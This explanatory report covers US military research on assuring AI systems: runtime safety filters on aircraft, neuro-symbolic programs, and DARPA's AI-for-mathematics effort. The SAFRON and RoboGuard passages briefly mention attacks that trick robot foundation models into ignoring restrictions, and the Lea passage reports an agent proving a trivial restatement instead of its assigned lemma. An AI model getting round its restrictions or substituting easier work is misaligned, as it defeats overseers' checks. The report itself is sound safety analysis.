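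AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, probably because the company counted later. Both counts come from organisations that developed the system and may include pilots who would have recovered on their own, but the 2016 case is hard to dispute. AFRL estimates that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths in crashes of this type. The Air Force extended the system to the F-35 in 2019, and technicians at Holloman Air Force Base were working on the F-16 version in March 2026, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

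Auto GCAS is the best evidence that runtime assurance can work in daily service. But it prevents collisions with the ground, which doesn't move and which engineers can map in advance. Its success is therefore weak evidence that a monitor could recognise every pedestrian near a truck.

### A safety filter on the X-62A

The X-62A is a modified F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test experimental control software. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report tests of a filter that blends the pilot's commands with those of a backup instead of switching abruptly. The backup makes a 180-degree turn at constant altitude. The filter continually simulates this turn from the aircraft's current state and calculates h, a measure of how close the aircraft would come to breaking a limit. The command sent to the aircraft is

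u = (1 − λ) u_pilot + λ u_backup, where λ = e^(−βh) for h ≥ 0.

The number β controls how early the filter intervenes. If β = 1, the backup's share of the command, λ, is 5% at h = 3 and 37% at h = 1. At h = 0 the backup has full control.

Singletary and colleagues proved that if h starts at zero or above, it will stay there whatever the pilot commands, as long as the aircraft behaves like the model and the backup works as assumed. The model treats the aircraft as a single point, leaves out wind and simplifies the response to the controls.

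In September 2024, the team completed 14 test points in five flights from Edwards Air Force Base. The pilot tried to cross a geofence, leave an altitude band of 18,700 to 22,700 feet, and exceed 4 g. In one test, the pilot kept rolling towards the geofence, but the filter held the aircraft parallel to it.

The measured force exceeded the limit by fractions of a g because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than the modeled ones. The paper nevertheless reports that the filter enforced every limit in all the tests. The aircraft also bounced gently near an altitude limit, and in some tests it lost speed quickly, a danger the filter did not cover. None of this caused an accident, but the proof did not account for it. Singletary also runs a company that develops such filters.

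These tests used a human pilot, although the X-62A can fly under AI control. A pilot who tries to break the limits is a reasonable substitute for a bad learned agent because the proof assumes little about the commands. But an agent might change its commands faster than a person can, which would test the model's simplified controls more severely.

### Learned agents in the air

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) program, begun in 2019, develops agents for air combat and has flown them on the X-62A. *AI Just Flew an F-16 Through a Real Missile Attack*, an article on the commercial aviation site MiGFlug, reports more than 60 flights between December 2022 and early 2026, though its figures need confirmation. The flights included a September 2023 dogfight against a human pilot in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other. In early 2026, an agent evaded a surface-to-air missile at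 Edwards that was simulated, despite the article's title.

MiGFlug also says that the safety pilots never had to disconnect an agent. Even if this is right, 60 flights without a takeover rule out only takeover rates above about 5% per flight, at 95% confidence. Commercial aviation allows the worst failures no more than about once in a billion flight hours. With so few flights, much of the case for safety depends on the pilot's ability to notice a problem and take over.

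The safety study *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) shows how engineers can combine these safeguards in a similar test. In a hypothetical flight called Have Leash, a neural network flies an aircraft back into formation with another. A monitor enforces a geofence and prevents collisions, and a safety pilot can take control at any time. The plan restricts the flight to daylight and requires a simulation of every scenario beforehand. It also includes testing the monitor with a scripted controller that can approach the limits on purpose, because a good network might never approach them.

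Companies are now trying to cover several dangers at once. Skoog explains in *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration* that NASA's research on this grew out of ground-collision avoidance. Logan (2025) announced in December that Shield AI, a defense contractor, was developing a set of monitors for its Hivemind autonomy software, in line with a newer version of the ASTM standard. The announcement is the company's description of its own research, not evidence that the monitors work. Monitors can also conflict. If one triggers a climb to avoid the ground and another triggers a descent to avoid an aircraft, designers must already have decided which takes priority.

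Another DARPA program, Learning Introspective Control (LINC), uses learning to handle changes in the vehicle itself. Aurora Flight Sciences, a Boeing company, says its learned controller made uncrewed boats safer in difficult conditions by adapting as they moved. Such a controller could help the truck when a wet road reduces its braking from 5 m/s² to 4. But if engineers used it as the fallback, they would again be relying on a learned component they might not be able to verify.

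## Does combining learning with symbolic reasoning make AI easier to assure?

Combining learning with symbolic reasoning makes it easier to assure the part of a system that draws conclusions from stated facts and rules. But a neural network usually has to supply the facts, and sound reasoning from a false fact can still cause an accident. DARPA's ANSR program tries to make the neural and symbolic parts correct each other. DARPA's public pages on the program report no measurements of how well this works.

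### The argument for a hybrid

DARPA started ANSR to address a weakness in runtime assurance. Its call for proposals, *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022), warned that learned components can trigger the fallback so often that the vehicle fails its mission. DARPA wanted components that would trigger the fallback less often.

DARPA began with the familiar complaint that learned systems can handle raw sensor data but are opaque and fail in unfamiliar conditions. It added that industry's practice of building ever larger models was unsustainable and of little use to armed forces short of data and computing power. This second argument has held up poorly. Two years later, DARPA wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024) that AI had come close to human performance in text generation and planning.

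Symbolic systems consist of rules, state machines or physical equations that people write, so engineers can analyse them. DARPA's evidence for this included the HACMS quadcopter. But such systems handle camera images poorly, and the people who write them can't foresee every situation. DARPA judged the Cyc knowledge base inadequate for many real tasks, even though it holds tens of millions of hand-written rules.

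The hypothesis is that a hybrid can have both strengths. DARPA attributed several failures of machine learning to methods that don't use background knowledge and that treat each set of data as unrelated to the rest. Suppose the truck detects a pedestrian in one camera image, misses her in the next and detects her again in the one after. A program with the rule that people don't vanish for a tenth of a second can infer that she was there the whole time.

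DARPA cited two early results in support. In 2020 Anderson and colleagues trained a controller as a small program that people could read and verify, and it avoided crashes in environments it had not trained in. In 2021 Gothoskar and colleagues used symbolic reasoning to correct a network's estimates of where objects were, which raised accuracy 30 to 40% above the baseline in several cases. Only the first result concerns verification, specifically of the small program. The second shows that reasoning can improve a network's answers.

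DARPA calls a system trustworthy if it meets three conditions:

- It is robust to changes that experts in the field would expect, and to deliberate attacks.
- An assurance framework supports it by gathering different kinds of evidence and analysing its safety and risks.
- It is predictable with respect to some specification and "models of fitness".

This definition doesn't require a proof about the whole system. DARPA expected that nobody could analyse every possible behaviour in advance, so it asked for methods that identify an "assured region", where the system provably meets its specification, and estimate the risk elsewhere.

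### A drone that watches a city

The program's test is a surveillance mission in a crowded city. A soldier marks an area, and an autonomous vehicle must explore it, avoid collisions and map who is friendly, hostile or neutral. It also carries an "effects payload", which can mean a weapon, under human supervision. Today soldiers steer drones by remote control and study the video themselves.

DARPA named eight organisations to develop the hybrid algorithms, including the University of California, Los Angeles, Carnegie Mellon and Monash. Four of the eight (SRI, Vanderbilt, Berkeley and Collins Aerospace) also work on specification and assurance. Systems & Technology Research supplies the test cases, and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory evaluates the results and acts as the red team.

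| Phase | Length | Planned test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 months | Separate tasks in simulation: safe manoeuvring with perfect perception; recognising activities while a human steers; map-building with both kinds of help |
| 2 | 15 months | All the tasks together, with no help |
| 3 | 15 months | A live mission at a military site |

The planner had perfect perception in Phase 1, so a good result there doesn't show whether the vehicle would stay safe when the planner relies on the vehicle's own perception network.

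DARPA wanted the new systems to beat existing ones by a factor of ten. It put the accuracy of existing object recognition at 60%, so for accuracy this target makes sense only if it means a tenfold cut in errors, from 40% to 4%. DARPA also wanted performance to drop by less than 5% when evaluators changed the scene, for example by altering how people and vehicles move. Both targets are needed, because a system that performs equally badly in every scene would meet the second one.

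### Three ways to connect a network to rules

Published designs differ in where they put the rules. ANSR partly funded the research on probabilistic circuits described below. The other two examples illustrate the approach, regardless of who funded them.

*NAVER* (2025) describes a program that reasons over the objects in a picture to find the one that matches a verbal description. For the truck, the description might be "the pedestrian behind the van".

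1. Neural networks propose objects and relations, each with a probability.
2. A language model translates the description into a short program in ProbLog, a language for rules that involve probabilities.
3. The ProbLog engine calculates how well each object fits.
4. An automaton, which moves through a fixed series of stages, checks the output along the way.

Suppose the networks assign a 90% probability that one object is a pedestrian, 95% that another is a van and 80% that the first is behind the second. If these judgments are independent, the program gives the match a probability of 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.8 ≈ 0.68. An engineer can prove that the engine calculates this correctly, but not that 90% was the right figure for the pedestrian or that the language model interpreted the description correctly. If the networks assign a 99% probability that a shop dummy is a pedestrian, the engine will still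 calculate correctly, but it will give the dummy a high probability of matching the description.

*Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, a 2022 paper that predates ANSR's contracts, builds rules into a network's final layer so that the network can only produce answers that satisfy them. Suppose the truck must never drive into a blocked lane, and its network assigns a 60% probability to the lane being blocked and, independently, a 70% probability to "drive". The final layer removes the forbidden combination and divides the other three probabilities by their total, 0.58.

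| Lane | Command | Network alone | With the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | Drive | 0.42 | 0 |
| Blocked | Stop | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Clear | Drive | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Clear | Stop | 0.12 | 0.21 |

The most likely answer is now "clear, drive". It satisfies the rule with certainty, but the truck drives on even though the lane was probably blocked, according to the network's output. The layer resolved the conflict by changing the fact instead of the command. A designer can prevent this by holding the facts constant and applying the rule only to the command, but then the layer can no longer correct a mistaken fact.

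Listing every combination of answers works for two yes-or-no questions, but 30 questions have over a billion combinations. Probabilistic circuits, the subject of *Restructuring Tractable Probabilistic Circuits* (2024), arrange the calculation as sums and products so a computer can add up the probability of all permitted cases without listing them. For some rules, the circuit itself becomes too large.

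*LogiCity* (2024) presents a simulated city of moving agents. At each step, the simulator turns each agent's surroundings into facts, such as whether the agent has reached a junction. An SMT solver then uses these facts and the traffic rules to work out what the agent should do, and the agent moves. The action provably follows from the facts and the rules, and the facts are true because the simulator reads them from its own map.

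A real truck has no such map. If its network gets each fact right 95% of the time, and a decision depends on five independent facts, all five are right in only 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% of decisions. In the other 23%, the solver applies the rules perfectly, but at least one of its facts is wrong. Suppose the truck must brake when a pedestrian is within 14 metres, and the network mistakes a person in a costume for a poster. The solver never receives the fact "pedestrian within 14 metres", so it concludes, correctly from the facts it has, that the truck may drive on.

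Reasoning can catch some of these errors. The rule about people who vanish will correct a miss in a single image. It won't help if the network mistakes the costume for a poster every time, because those mistakes are consistent with one another. A proof in these designs can therefore show, at most, that the action is acceptable if the facts are true and the rules express what people want.

### What the experiments have shown

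The published evidence for hybrids is mostly about performance. *NAVER*, for instance, reports better results than earlier systems that also broke the task into steps, which shows that explicit logic need not reduce accuracy. *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* (2025) addresses ANSR's question more directly. It compares networks joined to Scallop, a logic language that can be included in training, with systems that leave the reasoning to a second network. It tests them on images and speech, and its measures include robustness to corrupted inputs. The hybrids had advantages on some tasks but not all.

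There is less evidence from ANSR itself. SRI's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (DARPA)* describes TrinityNS, a framework that combines large pretrained models with logic programming, but reports no test results. It lists SRI's share of the program's funding as $5.4 million. ANSR also helped fund research behind the 2024 competition for neural network verifiers, so its researchers are still working on checking the networks directly.

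An independent judgment would have to come from the Johns Hopkins evaluators, whose findings aren't on DARPA's pages. The live mission may not have happened yet. If work began soon after DARPA named the teams in September 2023, the planned 48 months would end around September 2027. *Neuro-Symbolic AI for Military Applications* (2024) suggested that ANSR could "revolutionize" the military use of AI, but it noted that the program was at an early stage and offered no ANSR results to support the suggestion.

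### Have large general models made hybrids unnecessary?

ANSR's first premise was that learning alone would not be flexible enough for high levels of autonomy. Since 2022, though, general models trained on huge amounts of text and images have taken over many tasks for which researchers used to hand-build special structures. DARPA has accepted much of this. Its *Safe and Assured Foundation Robots for Open Environments (SAFRON)* call, which closed in January 2025, credits foundation models (large models adaptable to many tasks) with "transformational capabilities" in robots. A robot with such a model can follow instructions in everyday language in a place it has never seen, whereas older systems worked only in narrow conditions.

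Defenders of hybrids reply that good performance in trials is not enough for assurance. If a robot succeeds in 990 of 1,000 trials, nobody can tell from that result which instruction will make it fail. According to the SAFRON call, verifiers for neural networks do not scale to foundation models, and people can trick such models into ignoring their restrictions. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) finds a similar gap in the safeguards around these models. Most are designed to measure safety, while robotics engineers define forbidden states and design the controller to stay out of them.

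The reply is right, but it supports only part of the hypothesis. General models have weakened the claim that autonomous systems need symbolic reasoning to perform well. The claim that symbolic reasoning makes them easier to assure still stands, though it has yet to be proved for hybrid systems. SRI's framework and *NAVER* both use large models to turn raw data into symbols, a step that verifiers can't handle. A better model makes fewer mistakes at that step, which is valuable, but the guarantee still depends on the model's answers.

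### CLARA puts the reasoning inside the learning

DARPA's next attempt, the CLARA program, addresses how companies usually combine the two methods. According to DARPA's *CLARA* page, the industry tacks specialised reasoning tools onto a large language model, which gives weak assurance. According to DARPA's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026), the learned model in such a design sends requests to an outside reasoner, whereas DARPA wants logic used both in training the model and in producing each answer.

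Grosof (2026), in *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, gives DeepProbLog as an example. Suppose a network must learn to read handwritten digits, but the training data give only the sum of each pair. If the sum is 1, the digits are 0 and 1 in some order, so the program calculates

P(sum = 1) = P(first is 0) × P(second is 1) + P(first is 1) × P(second is 0).

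Training adjusts the network to make this probability larger. The network thus learns the digits from the rule of addition, without anyone labelling them.

Tight integration does not guarantee that the symbols have their intended meaning. Suppose a network learns to recognise red and green traffic lights from pairs of pictures, and the only feedback is whether the two lights match. If a and b are the probabilities it gives to "red" for each picture, then

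P(match) = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

If a network labels every red light green and every green light red, a becomes 1 − a and b becomes 1 − b, and the result is unchanged. The network would score perfectly in training, and every proof about matching would remain valid, but a car relying on it would drive through red lights. Engineers who notice this particular error can correct it with a few labelled pictures.

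CLARA requires a system to prove every answer automatically, in a form that people can follow, and to make no more errors than the best existing system. Computing time may grow no faster than a polynomial function of the input size. To show how this might be possible, Grosof considers 600 yes-or-no statements, which have 2⁶⁰⁰ combinations. If the statements fall into 60 independent groups of ten, the system needs only 60 × 2¹⁰ = 61,440 numbers. One bidder asked what happens when a system has to discover these groups from data, and DARPA answered that it expected this to be one of the technical challenges.

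Grosof, who manages the program, also points to an earlier project of his own, in which rules checked whether transactions complied with a banking regulation. He reports that it was about 1,000 times faster than the largely manual process and raised about a hundredth as many false alarms. This is good evidence that rules work where the facts arrive as text and numbers, but weaker evidence that they work for targets in a camera image. One of his military examples is a ban on attacks too close to a school bus, and even a rule built deep into the model won't prevent such an attack if the model doesn't recognise the bus.

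Another bidder pointed out to DARPA that a reasoner's guarantee is only as good as the probabilities it receives, and that someone must decide how likely a threat has to be before an attack near a school bus is acceptable. DARPA replied that systems should report how uncertain each probability is, for example with upper and lower bounds. This would help a commander, but it wouldn't settle what level of risk is acceptable.

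Each award is worth up to $2 million over two years. Proposals were due on April 17, 2026, and DARPA told bidders to assume a June start. DARPA's page lists no winners, and the first phase should last 15 months, so results are unlikely before late 2027. Outside DARPA, the Defense Department is also backing a new five-year, $7.5 million university project on the mathematics of combining learning with rule-based reasoning (Ventsias, 2026, *UMD Researcher Helps Lay the Mathematical Foundation*).

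### SAFRON starts with the foundation model

SAFRON researchers keep the large model and study how far anyone can assure a robot that uses one. The program is much smaller than ANSR, with each award paying $100,000 to $300,000 for about a year of one researcher's time. Unusually, DARPA also invited negative results, such as a proof that every robot of a certain kind has some short instruction that makes it misbehave.

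*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025) describes one product, RoboGuard. An engineer gives it general safety rules and a description of the robot. As the robot works, RoboGuard uses the robot's current map of its surroundings to turn the rules into exact specifications for that place. "Do not block an emergency exit" might become "never stop in area 4". RoboGuard then checks the robot's plan against these specifications. In tests with attacks designed to make robots misbehave, it cut the share of unsafe plans that the robots carried out from 92% to under 2.5%.

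That is a large improvement, but the rate was measured on chosen attacks. The formal check also begins only after software has decided what the general rules mean in a given place. If the map labels the emergency exit as a cupboard, the software never generates the specification for area 4.

*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) proposes a way round this for simpler dangers. The foundation model handles language and images, while a small separate network handles safety using only a few measurements, such as laser distances and the robot's position. Existing tools can verify the small network, and its inputs need little interpretation. The design suits rules about collisions and boundaries but can't enforce one about school buses, and according to the paper, training may still leave the small network unsafe in rare situations. In *Beyond alignment*, Robey, Ravichandran and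 colleagues (2026) likewise argue for several layers of safeguards that take account of the robot's surroundings.

### AIQ tries to predict what a model can do

DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ) program looks for mathematics that predicts a model's abilities without changing the model's design. DARPA's *AIQ* explains that people now test AI with quizzes, but a model that answers a question correctly may fail when the question is reworded. DARPA wants theories that also predict how a model will do on questions it hasn't been tested on.

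The 2024 call divides the problem into levels. Researchers start with single problems, then move to whole classes of problems, and finally try to predict which model design will suit a given class. For single problems, the prediction must come within 5% of the test result. One tool the call suggests is Lipschitz continuity, a limit on how fast a function can change:

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L × (distance between x and y).

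Suppose a model's score changes by at most L times the distance between two inputs. If L is 2 and a tested input scores 0.9, any input within a distance of 0.1 must score at least 0.7, even if nobody tests it. For a large model, the provable L may be so big that the guarantee is useless. Two sentences with the same meaning can also be far apart in the numbers the model receives.

Meeting the 5% target would also not make a model safe. If a theory predicts that the truck's language model will misread 2% of instructions, and tests find exactly that, the truck still misreads one instruction in 50 even though the prediction was perfect. Accurate predictions would help officials decide where to use a model, which is closer to DARPA's stated aim.

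AIQ has two phases of 18 months each. DARPA awarded SRI a contract on May 15, 2025, according to SAM Daily's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025). Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) announced a $3.7 million contract to test the mathematicians' predictions on full-size models. Kitware's first reported result, from December 2025, is a workshop paper on "evaluation cards", which record what developers claim about a system and under what conditions. The cards could make such claims easier to check, but the mathematicians still have to provide the guarantees.

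## Why does DARPA fund AI for pure mathematics, and what has come of it?

DARPA funds AI for pure mathematics because it believes faster mathematics would help with problems such as codebreaking, and that AI able to do research mathematics would be more capable in general. By November 2026, university teams in its expMath program had built new tools and used one to check the main theorems of seven research papers. DARPA's page on the program lists no scores against the program's goals. AI companies have claimed much larger results.

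### Why DARPA wants faster mathematics

The Air Force was already funding formal mathematics in the 2010s, including work on homotopy type theory, an approach to the foundations of mathematics that suits proof assistants. DARPA's expMath funds AI that helps people find and write proofs.

DARPA's main argument in 2025 was that mathematics advances slowly. *Professor Calculus*, in The Telegraph India, reported that Patrick Shafto, who manages the program, gave a presentation with a slide headed "Math is sloooowwww". The slide showed that the number of published papers had stagnated in mathematics over the last century while growing rapidly in the life and technical sciences. Paper counts are a crude measure of progress, since one proof can settle a question that hundreds of papers left open. Shafto also called mathematics a "great test bed" for what AI systems found hardest.

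Andrew Granville, a mathematician at the University of Montreal, said he was sure the program "isn't 100 per cent innocent", though he stressed that he was speculating. DARPA's call for proposals openly lists hard problems that better mathematics might solve, starting with how to factor semiprimes (products of two primes) faster. Some widely used encryption depends on nobody being able to do this quickly. The list also includes quantum computing, climate models and theories of cybersecurity.

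According to the call, progress is slow because mathematicians have to find useful lemmas by hand and proving each one takes many attempts. Andrew Wiles's original proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had a gap that took more than a year to fix. DARPA particularly emphasizes finding lemmas because a good one can be reused in other problems. It argues that mathematics advances through better understanding, which a technically correct proof may not provide.

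Proof assistants can catch gaps like the one in Wiles's proof, but someone first has to translate the proof into a formal language the software can check. DARPA wants AI to do this translation (autoformalization) and to turn the formal proof back into prose that a mathematician can learn from.

Shafto has since named trust as the bottleneck instead, in Mint's *AI models could offer mathematicians a common language* (June 2026). The article's example is Thomas Hales's 1998 proof about the densest way to stack spheres, which other mathematicians took more than a decade to accept. The change of emphasis makes sense, because by 2026 AI could produce plausible proofs much faster than anyone could check them.

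### What happens when a lemma goes missing

The proof that √2 is not a fraction shows how DARPA's missing-lemma test might work. The proof begins with the assumption that √2 equals a fraction a/b in lowest terms.

1. Then a² = 2b², so a² is even.
2. By a lemma, if n² is even then n is even. So a is even, and we can write a = 2c.
3. Then 4c² = 2b², so b² = 2c². By the same lemma, b is even.
4. But a and b can't both be even if the fraction is in lowest terms, so √2 is not a fraction.

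The evaluators delete the lemma in step 2. The system has to propose it, or an equivalent such as "the square of an odd number is odd", then state it in a language such as Lean and prove it. One way to prove it is to write an odd number as 2k + 1, so that its square is 2(2k² + 2k) + 1, which is odd. Finally, the system has to explain the proof in ordinary language.

If errors are independent, a system that gets each of the four steps right 97% of the time would get all four right about 89% of the time (0.97⁴), just short of DARPA's 90% target.

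The first step is hard to grade. Any two proved statements are logically equivalent, because each follows from the other together with the usual axioms, so a proof assistant can't decide whether a different lemma deserves credit. A system could also propose the theorem itself as the missing lemma, which would be useless because it makes the rest of the proof trivial. Someone has to judge whether the proposed lemma serves the same purpose in the proof as the original.

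### How a high score could mislead

The lemma about even squares probably appears thousands of times in a language model's training data, so a correct answer would show only memorization. The real test problems could have the same flaw, because DARPA's call suggests drawing some of them from standard textbooks, including one from 1979, that are probably in the training data of most large models.

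Suppose a test has 100 problems, and the missing lemmas for 80 of them were in the model's training data. If the model reproduces all 80, it can score 90% by solving only 10 of the other 20, a 50% success rate on new problems. DARPA requires evaluators to include lemmas not in the training set, but companies rarely disclose what they trained their models on. The safest solution is to use unpublished results.

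A wrong formal statement can also spoil the result, even when the proof is valid. In a discussion of an AI formalization by the company Math Inc., Jason Rute gave the example of translating "½ < 1" into Lean as "1/2 < 1". By default, Lean treats these as whole numbers and rounds the division down, so 1/2 is 0. Lean accepts the proof, but the proof only shows that 0 is less than 1. Poiroux (2025), in *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion*, replied that mistranslations had happened a few times in the company's project. The AI agent sometimes skipped the faulty lemmas in later steps and sometimes used them.

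DARPA's speed target, a hundredth of a graduate student's time, could also be misleading. If the student takes 50 hours, the system must finish in 30 minutes. But if a mathematician then spends five hours checking that the formal statement means what it should, the total is 5.5 hours, only about nine times faster than the student.

The test also doesn't match how mathematicians are likely to use such a tool. DARPA calls the product a "co-author", but its *Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) explains that the evaluations will focus on fully automated systems. DARPA wants human subjects only to confirm that the AI is faster, and it isn't studying how people and AI work together. In a survey cited by NYU's team, about 82% of students and researchers preferred to keep full or partial control over formalization.

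### The 13 teams and the kickoff date

DARPA selected 13 university-based teams on March 21, 2026, according to UCLA Samueli Newsroom's *UCLA Team Awarded $5 Million DARPA Contract to Develop AI for Math* (2026).

The head of Axiom also presented her company's technology at the kickoff. She founded the company only in March 2025, according to Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*. This is further evidence that the kickoff took place in March 2026 and not in March 2025, the date on DARPA's *Exponentiating Mathematics* page. The program should therefore run until about early 2029.

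UCLA's three-year project includes Terence Tao, who won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. The project will use Lean and Isabelle and focus on partial differential equations, number theory and complexity theory, the three fields DARPA asked evaluators to cover.

NYU's team plans to translate in both directions between Lean and LaTeX, the typesetting system mathematicians use for papers. NYU Tandon's *NYU to Participate in Federal Effort to Build AI Collaborator for Mathematics* estimates that an expert now needs a day to several weeks to formalize one page. The team also wants its assistants to learn how individual mathematicians write and reason.

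The University of Maryland and MIT received $2.6 million, according to Maryland Today's *UMD to Lead DARPA-Funded Effort to Accelerate Mathematical Discovery With AI*. They want to record how experts break problems down, including their failed attempts, and train AI on these records.

UCI Mathematics (2026) announced another $2.6 million award, shared by UC Irvine and the University of Southern California. UC Irvine News' *UC Irvine, USC receive $2.6 million DARPA grant for AI* (2025), whose date also seems to be a year too early, describes a study of experts who use AI on unsolved problems. The study is meant to measure both AI's accuracy and its effect on discovery, which would cover part of what DARPA's automated tests miss.

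### What the teams have produced

The most substantial result so far comes from Maryland. Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Library*, present Theo, a group of AI agents that translates research papers into Lean. They used it to formalize and prove the main theorems of seven papers, five from a leading conference on theoretical computer science and two that were recent OpenAI manuscripts.

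Research papers often use concepts that Lean's mathematical library doesn't contain, so Theo has to define them first. It tests each definition by trying to prove simple facts that should follow from it. For example, if someone had defined "half" as Lean's whole-number 1/2, which equals 0, the proof that "half plus half is one" would fail. Other agents translate each formal statement back into English and compare it with the original. The proving agents can't make a statement easier by changing it, because a separate program checks that it stays the same, character for character.

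Soltani Moakhar and colleagues still had human experts check the final statements. They argue that no program can confirm that a formal statement matches one in ordinary language, because a computer has no exact version of the original to compare it with.

Theo uses some results from earlier papers as axioms, which Lean takes as true without proof. Two of the seven formalizations needed no such axioms, and the others needed one to three each. A false axiom could lead Lean to accept a false theorem, so experts have to check the axioms as carefully as the main statement.

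Theo also found that one of the conference papers relied on a lemma that is false as written, and produced a counterexample that Lean checked. The paper's theorem may still be true, but its published proof doesn't work. This is good evidence that formalization can find errors that expert reviewers miss.

None of this tests DARPA's central idea, because Theo started with papers in which people or another AI had already found the argument. It did find its own proofs for all 32 problems in a random sample from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition. But these problems came with correct formal statements, so Theo didn't have to translate them, and DARPA wanted to move beyond competition problems.

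NYU's main result, *Lea* (Patel, Arturi and colleagues, 2026), describes a system that gives the mathematician a larger role by letting them step in while the AI is working. Its case study is about counting the ways to write a whole number as a sum. There are five ways to write 4: 4, 3+1, 2+2, 2+1+1 and 1+1+1+1. If you draw each sum as rows of dots, you can sort the sums by the largest square of dots in the top left corner. For 2+2, that square is 2 × 2, and for the other four sums it is a single dot. A known formula counts all the sums by sorting them this way.

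A mathematician outlined the argument in chat messages, and Lea wrote the complete proof in Lean. The proof took 28 human messages, most of which just confirmed the AI's proposals. Near the end, one of Lea's agents needed correction because it had proved a trivial restatement of an earlier lemma instead of the one it was assigned. A proof checker alone would not have flagged the error, because the restatement was true.

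Lea's tool for writing papers therefore has two labels. A result is "verified" when its proof passes the automatic checks, and "audited" only when a mathematician has confirmed that the statement means what the author intended. If anyone later changes the statement, the proof or a file that it depends on, the tool removes the "audited" label. Patel and colleagues offer one case study, on a formula that was already known, and do not compare the tool with others.

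Other work under NYU's agreement includes *LeanPRM* (2026), on checking proofs written in ordinary language, and several papers in mathematical analysis in which AI had a supporting role. In *Symmetric Kahane--Salem--Zygmund Inequalities and the Supremum Norm* (2026), AI checked several proofs and compared different ways to state the results. In *Typical Bohnenblust--Hille Ratios* (2026), the mathematicians used ChatGPT to test their ideas but credit the central ones to themselves. The analysis papers show that mathematicians find the tools useful, but not that AI can find good lemmas.

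### How companies overtook DARPA's starting point

In its March 2025 call, DARPA complained that work on AI for mathematics was aimed at high-school olympiads instead of professional research, but this is no longer the case.

In September 2025, Math Inc. announced that its Gauss agent had formalized a strong version of the prime number theorem, which estimates how many primes are below a given number. According to Rute, this took about three weeks, compared with about 18 months for an earlier project on the theorem, where many people were still learning Lean. People wrote the detailed plan that Gauss followed and added steps when it got stuck. Other mathematicians noticed that the result contained only about 30 definitions, all of them basic, and few of the abstractions that a human team would probably have created.

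Companies have since tried projects with far more definitions. In November 2026, Axiom said its agents had formalized the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages on algebraic geometry and related fields. Mehta reports that the formalization has about 16 million lines of code, or roughly 2,100 per page. Nobody can read all of that, so readers depend on Lean to check the proofs and on some smaller check of the definitions and statements.

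AI has also started to solve open problems. In May 2026, Google DeepMind reported that its AlphaProof Nexus agent had solved nine of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with proofs checked in Lean, according to The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind claims AI progress after AlphaProof Nexus solves 9 Erdos math*. In September, OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion and is one of the examples DARPA had named for its evaluations. OpenAI said that finding the solution took 88 hours and formalizing and verifying it took another 17, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

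On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The next day it withdrew three. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. He considered seven relevant, and only one had a formal proof in Lean.

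By late November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean formalization, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable but worried about serious errors in those that Lean had not checked. Even for the formalized results, mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statements match the claims in the text.

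These results can't be compared directly with DARPA's 90% goal. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Open problems are also much harder than most missing lemmas. Still, the release makes it hard to argue that AI needs DARPA's help to do mathematics at a professional level.

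### What can a public program still add?

The best remaining argument for expMath is its evaluation. OpenAI chose its own problems and decided which answers to publish, and Sutherland has asked the company to release the problems its model failed to solve. A government evaluator could set the same new problems for every system and publish all the scores.

A group of 11 mathematicians tried something similar with First Proof. They chose ten research questions that they had solved but not published, encrypted the answers, and released the questions on February 5, 2026. They released the answers eight days later, according to Harvard Gazette's *When you do the math, humans still rule* (2026). The Indian Express' *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026) reports that none of the organizers had ties to AI companies.

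This design largely prevents leakage, but each question can be used only once, and ten questions are too few to measure a success rate precisely. If a system solved nine of them, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to nearly 100%. With 180 correct answers out of 200, the range would narrow to about 85% to 94%. Volunteers would struggle to write 200 unpublished research questions every six months, but DARPA could pay people to do it. If the first six-month period began in March 2026, the first test was due around September.

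DARPA also encourages its teams to release their software openly, and NYU has done so with Lea. Open release is useful but not unique to government programs. The AI for Math Fund, which also supports open tools, gave $18 million to 29 teams in its first round, according to Georgia Tech's *Anton Leykin Awarded AI for Math Fund Grant* (2025).

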